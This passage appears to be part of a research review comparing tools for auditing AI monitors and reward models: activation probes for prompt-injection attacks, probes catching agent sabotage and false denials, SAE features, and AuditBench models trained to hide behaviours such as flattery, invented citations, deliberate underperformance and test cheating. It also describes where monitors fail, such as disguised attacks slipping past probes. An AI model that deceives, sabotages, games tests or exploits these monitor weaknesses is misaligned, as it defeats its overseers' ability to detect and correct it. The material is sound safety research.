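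Taking the highest score from any short stretch of text would catch those 20 tokens, but a long harmless document has thousands of such stretches, and any one of them could look suspicious. The probe the researchers selected for further tests scores windows of ten tokens, using learned weights for the tokens within each window, and keeps the highest score.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
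|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with an instruction | 13.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, so its results on long ones are good evidence that the design change worked. Training an earlier kind of probe directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

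The look-alikes are a partial test for surface cues. They include questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks. The selected probe flagged few of them, so it cannot be treating all security vocabulary as a sign of harm. But the look-alikes and the attacks are separate texts rather than edited versions of each other, and the probe was trained on similar look-alikes. Its error rate was much higher on unfamiliar material, where it missed 42 percent of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised.

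Kramár and colleagues recommend pairing a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair had a lower error rate than either classifier alone. A shortcut in the probe could still cause errors, because a prompt that the probe confidently misclassifies never reaches the language model.

### Training a probe on a handful of examples

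If an AI system misbehaves only rarely, developers may have just a few confirmed cases to train on. Three examples of misconduct will share many incidental properties, and a probe could learn any of them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested whether adding many ordinary examples helps. In principle it should, because a property that also appears in hundreds of ordinary examples cannot separate them from the misconduct.

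Researchers trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, using many more negative examples than positive ones, instead of equal numbers, raised the mean AUC by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

This work contains no direct test for surface cues. The closest is a transfer test, in which probes trained on spam emails classified spam text messages. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate by 0.031. The improvement on email therefore mostly did not carry over to text messages.

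Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Adding a small amount helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but performance fell when they multiplied the examples by 10 or 20. They suspect that the probes began to detect the language model's style, which would be a shortcut introduced by the generated data.

### Detecting sabotage and false denials

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) paid more attention to incidental cues. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has good reason to treat as false, for example because it contradicts an earlier tool result. They balanced the two classes for length and number of messages. Where a model had produced the false statements itself, they also added examples written by other means, so that the probe could not use a text's origin to predict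 its label.

One way to check an agent's work with a probe is to append a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The monitor scores the transcript once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", then subtracts one score from the other. This is a paired edit built into the monitor, because the two inputs differ only in the answer. The subtraction cancels the effect of any transcript feature that raises both scores equally.

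The researchers used these probes to monitor agents instructed to complete a hidden task alongside their ordinary work. The probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 on the BashArena environments. The best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the difference was larger for one agent, Qwen3.5-397B. The best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of that agent's relevant steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3.

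The comparison favours the probes in one respect. The agent's internal activity could reflect its instruction to pursue the hidden task, whereas the text monitors had access to neither its system prompt nor its reasoning. A probe might therefore detect the instruction and not the sabotage. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting steps from before the agent began the hidden task as negatives. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

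A separate experiment removed differences in the text altogether. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so only that model's denial was false. A probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.995, which no classifier of the text alone could do. However, the models also differ in their weights, so the probe might have detected a by-product of the training.

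Another of their models addresses that concern. Training made it favour a fictional cloud provider when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, but not when it identified the user as a free customer. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers and 2 percent of those to free customers. The weights were identical in both cases, but the system prompts differed. The researchers suggest that the model behaves as a different persona for free customers, and that the denial may count as true for that persona.

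Results for other hidden goals were less uniform. The AUC was at least 0.904 for five of the eight models, but 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Across all eight, the probe's median AUC was 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" in reply to the question worked just as well, with a median of 0.913. The large training set and the more complex probe therefore brought no clear advantage over asking the model for this task.

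### Finding safety features in a reward model

Developers train reward models on pairs of responses, so auditors can look for internal features that are more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with two reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's internal activity and recorded the features at the last token of each sentence.

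For feature i, let h⁺ be its total activity over all preferred responses and h⁻ its total over all rejected ones. Its score is

s_i = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from dominating the ranking. With C = 100, a feature with totals of 80 and 20 scores 60/200, or 0.30. A feature that appears only in preferred responses, with a total of 2, scores 2/102, or about 0.02. Without C, this rare feature would get the maximum score of 1.

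GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features that received a 5. This step makes the method unsuitable for finding shortcuts, because it discards the features an auditor would want to examine. A feature for response length or for a stock phrase might separate the pairs very well, but GPT-4o would give it a low rating.

The top feature also shows how hard it is to name what a feature detects. GPT-4o described it as marking content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But its score was +0.59, and by the formula a positive score means it was more active in the preferred responses, which should be the safer ones. It more likely responds whenever harm is the topic, including when a response explains why something is wrong.

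Shi and colleagues tested whether the features were useful by using them to find training pairs with doubtful labels. They removed the 4 percent of pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe compared with the rejected one, then retrained the reward models. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, rose from 92.3 to 94.2 percent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent for the larger one. Removing random pairs instead gave 93.0 and 94.3 percent. Accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall.

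The gains are small, and removing more data gave slightly smaller ones. They suggest that the features help identify bad training examples, but they don't show whether the original reward models' scores depended on those features. Testing that would require changing the features and measuring the scores.

### Removing a preference for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made that kind of change. Many reward models give higher scores to responses with headings, lists and bold type, even when a plainer response is more accurate. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 Markdown-formatted responses and produce a plain copy of each by deleting only the formatting marks. They ran both versions through a reward model and used an existing SAE to measure how much each feature's activity changed.

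The method scores each feature by roughly μ/σ², where μ is the feature's average increase under Markdown and σ² is the variance of that increase, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all features. A small constant prevents division by zero. A feature that rises by a similar amount in every pair thus ranks above one that rises sharply in a few. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero and rebuilds the model's internal activity from the remaining ones, without retraining anything.

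The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which measures how often a model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one. The correct response has better formatting in the Easy part, worse formatting in the Hard part, and the same formatting as the incorrect one in the Normal part. The table gives average accuracy over the six models. The last row is for a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain responses from the model's internal values.

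| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten SAE features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Setting the features to zero raised accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points and lowered it on Easy by 5.1. Some loss on Easy is expected, because formatting favored the correct response there. The loss of about one point on Normal is a real drawback, since formatting cannot help or hurt there. Most of the bias also remained. A reward model that ignored presentation should do about equally well on Easy and Hard, but the gap between them shrank only from 41.9 to 29.5 points. Other differences in style, such as length, may account for part of the remaining gap.

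An SAE reconstructs internal activations imperfectly, so using the reconstruction changes the scores even when every feature stays on. Running the test with no features set to zero, or with ten random features set to zero, would show how much of the result comes from the chosen features.

Reusing the ten features from one reward model in the other five had worse side effects. The reward model Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on Hard, but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on Easy and from 73.8 to 63.4 percent on Normal. Tulu then did better when the correct response was the plainer one, so the edit had reversed its bias. The edit had also damaged its ability to judge content.

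Formatting suits this method well because a program can add or remove it without changing the words. Even so, the automatic descriptions of features were unreliable. One feature responded to the double asterisks that Markdown uses for bold type, but GPT-4o-mini described it as marking "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". An auditor who searched the descriptions for formatting would have missed this feature, but comparing the paired responses revealed it without using a description.

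Researchers have made similar repairs to guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced a learned wording bias in several guards to unbalanced training data. Switching off a small set of internal components reduced the resulting errors by about 79 percent on the paper's two main benchmarks. Retraining is the other main option. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that probes and text guards both respond to how plainly a request states its harm, and that training a guard on matched wordings made it rely much less on this cue.

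### SAEs against simpler tools

An SAE takes effort to train and interpret, so it should do better than an easier method. In the SAFER experiments, the easier method was to remove the training pairs whose labels were least supported by the reward model's own scores. At 4 percent removal, the SAE gave higher safety accuracy than this method, with 94.2 versus 92.8 percent in the smaller model and 96.5 versus 94.5 percent in the larger.

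Sun and colleagues conclude from their own comparison that effective debiasing requires an SAE, but the alternative they tested was weak. It subtracts the same vector d from every response, whether formatted or plain, and

(h_Markdown − d) − (h_plain − d) = h_Markdown − h_plain

At the first layer where it is applied, the subtraction leaves the difference between the two versions unchanged. Later layers change the difference, but mainly because the subtraction has pushed both versions into an unfamiliar range. A fairer alternative would remove only the part of each response's activity that lies along d, which would bring the two versions closer together.

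Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *AuditBench*, testing auditing tools on models with known hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

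The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool. They counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, which is a fairly generous standard.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under audit, and raised the rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. None of them needed access to the model's internal activity. SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of training. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 percent. The steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained for, so the agent followed false leads.

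SAEs did help in individual cases. With a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using an SAE, which surfaced features about regulation and criticism of government. Two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never guessed the behaviour.

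Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can reveal relevant evidence without leading the auditor to the right conclusion. The people in the blind test of relevance maps had similar difficulty when nobody told them what to look for. The result also depends on the auditor, and a more capable agent might have used the same features better.

AuditBench tests chat models, and its results may not carry over to classifiers. Varied prompts work so well on chat models because a chat model can reveal a behaviour in its answers. A probe or reward model returns only a number. Varied prompts can still expose its errors, but it cannot describe its behaviour in conversation, so internal tools might be more useful for auditing it.

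### Translating internal activity into text

An SAE gives the auditor a long list of features to interpret. Some newer tools instead describe what they find in ordinary language. AuditBench included one called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It was one of the two best internal tools. The agent did better with it than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and identified the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

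Anthropic has developed a related method, natural language autoencoders, in which researchers train Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company says its plain-language techniques make it easier to detect and guard against unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

A translator is itself a trained model, so it could also learn shortcuts. If certain internal activity usually accompanies deception in its training data, the translator may report deception whenever that activity appears. Auditors can test for this with paired edits, as they would with any other classifier.
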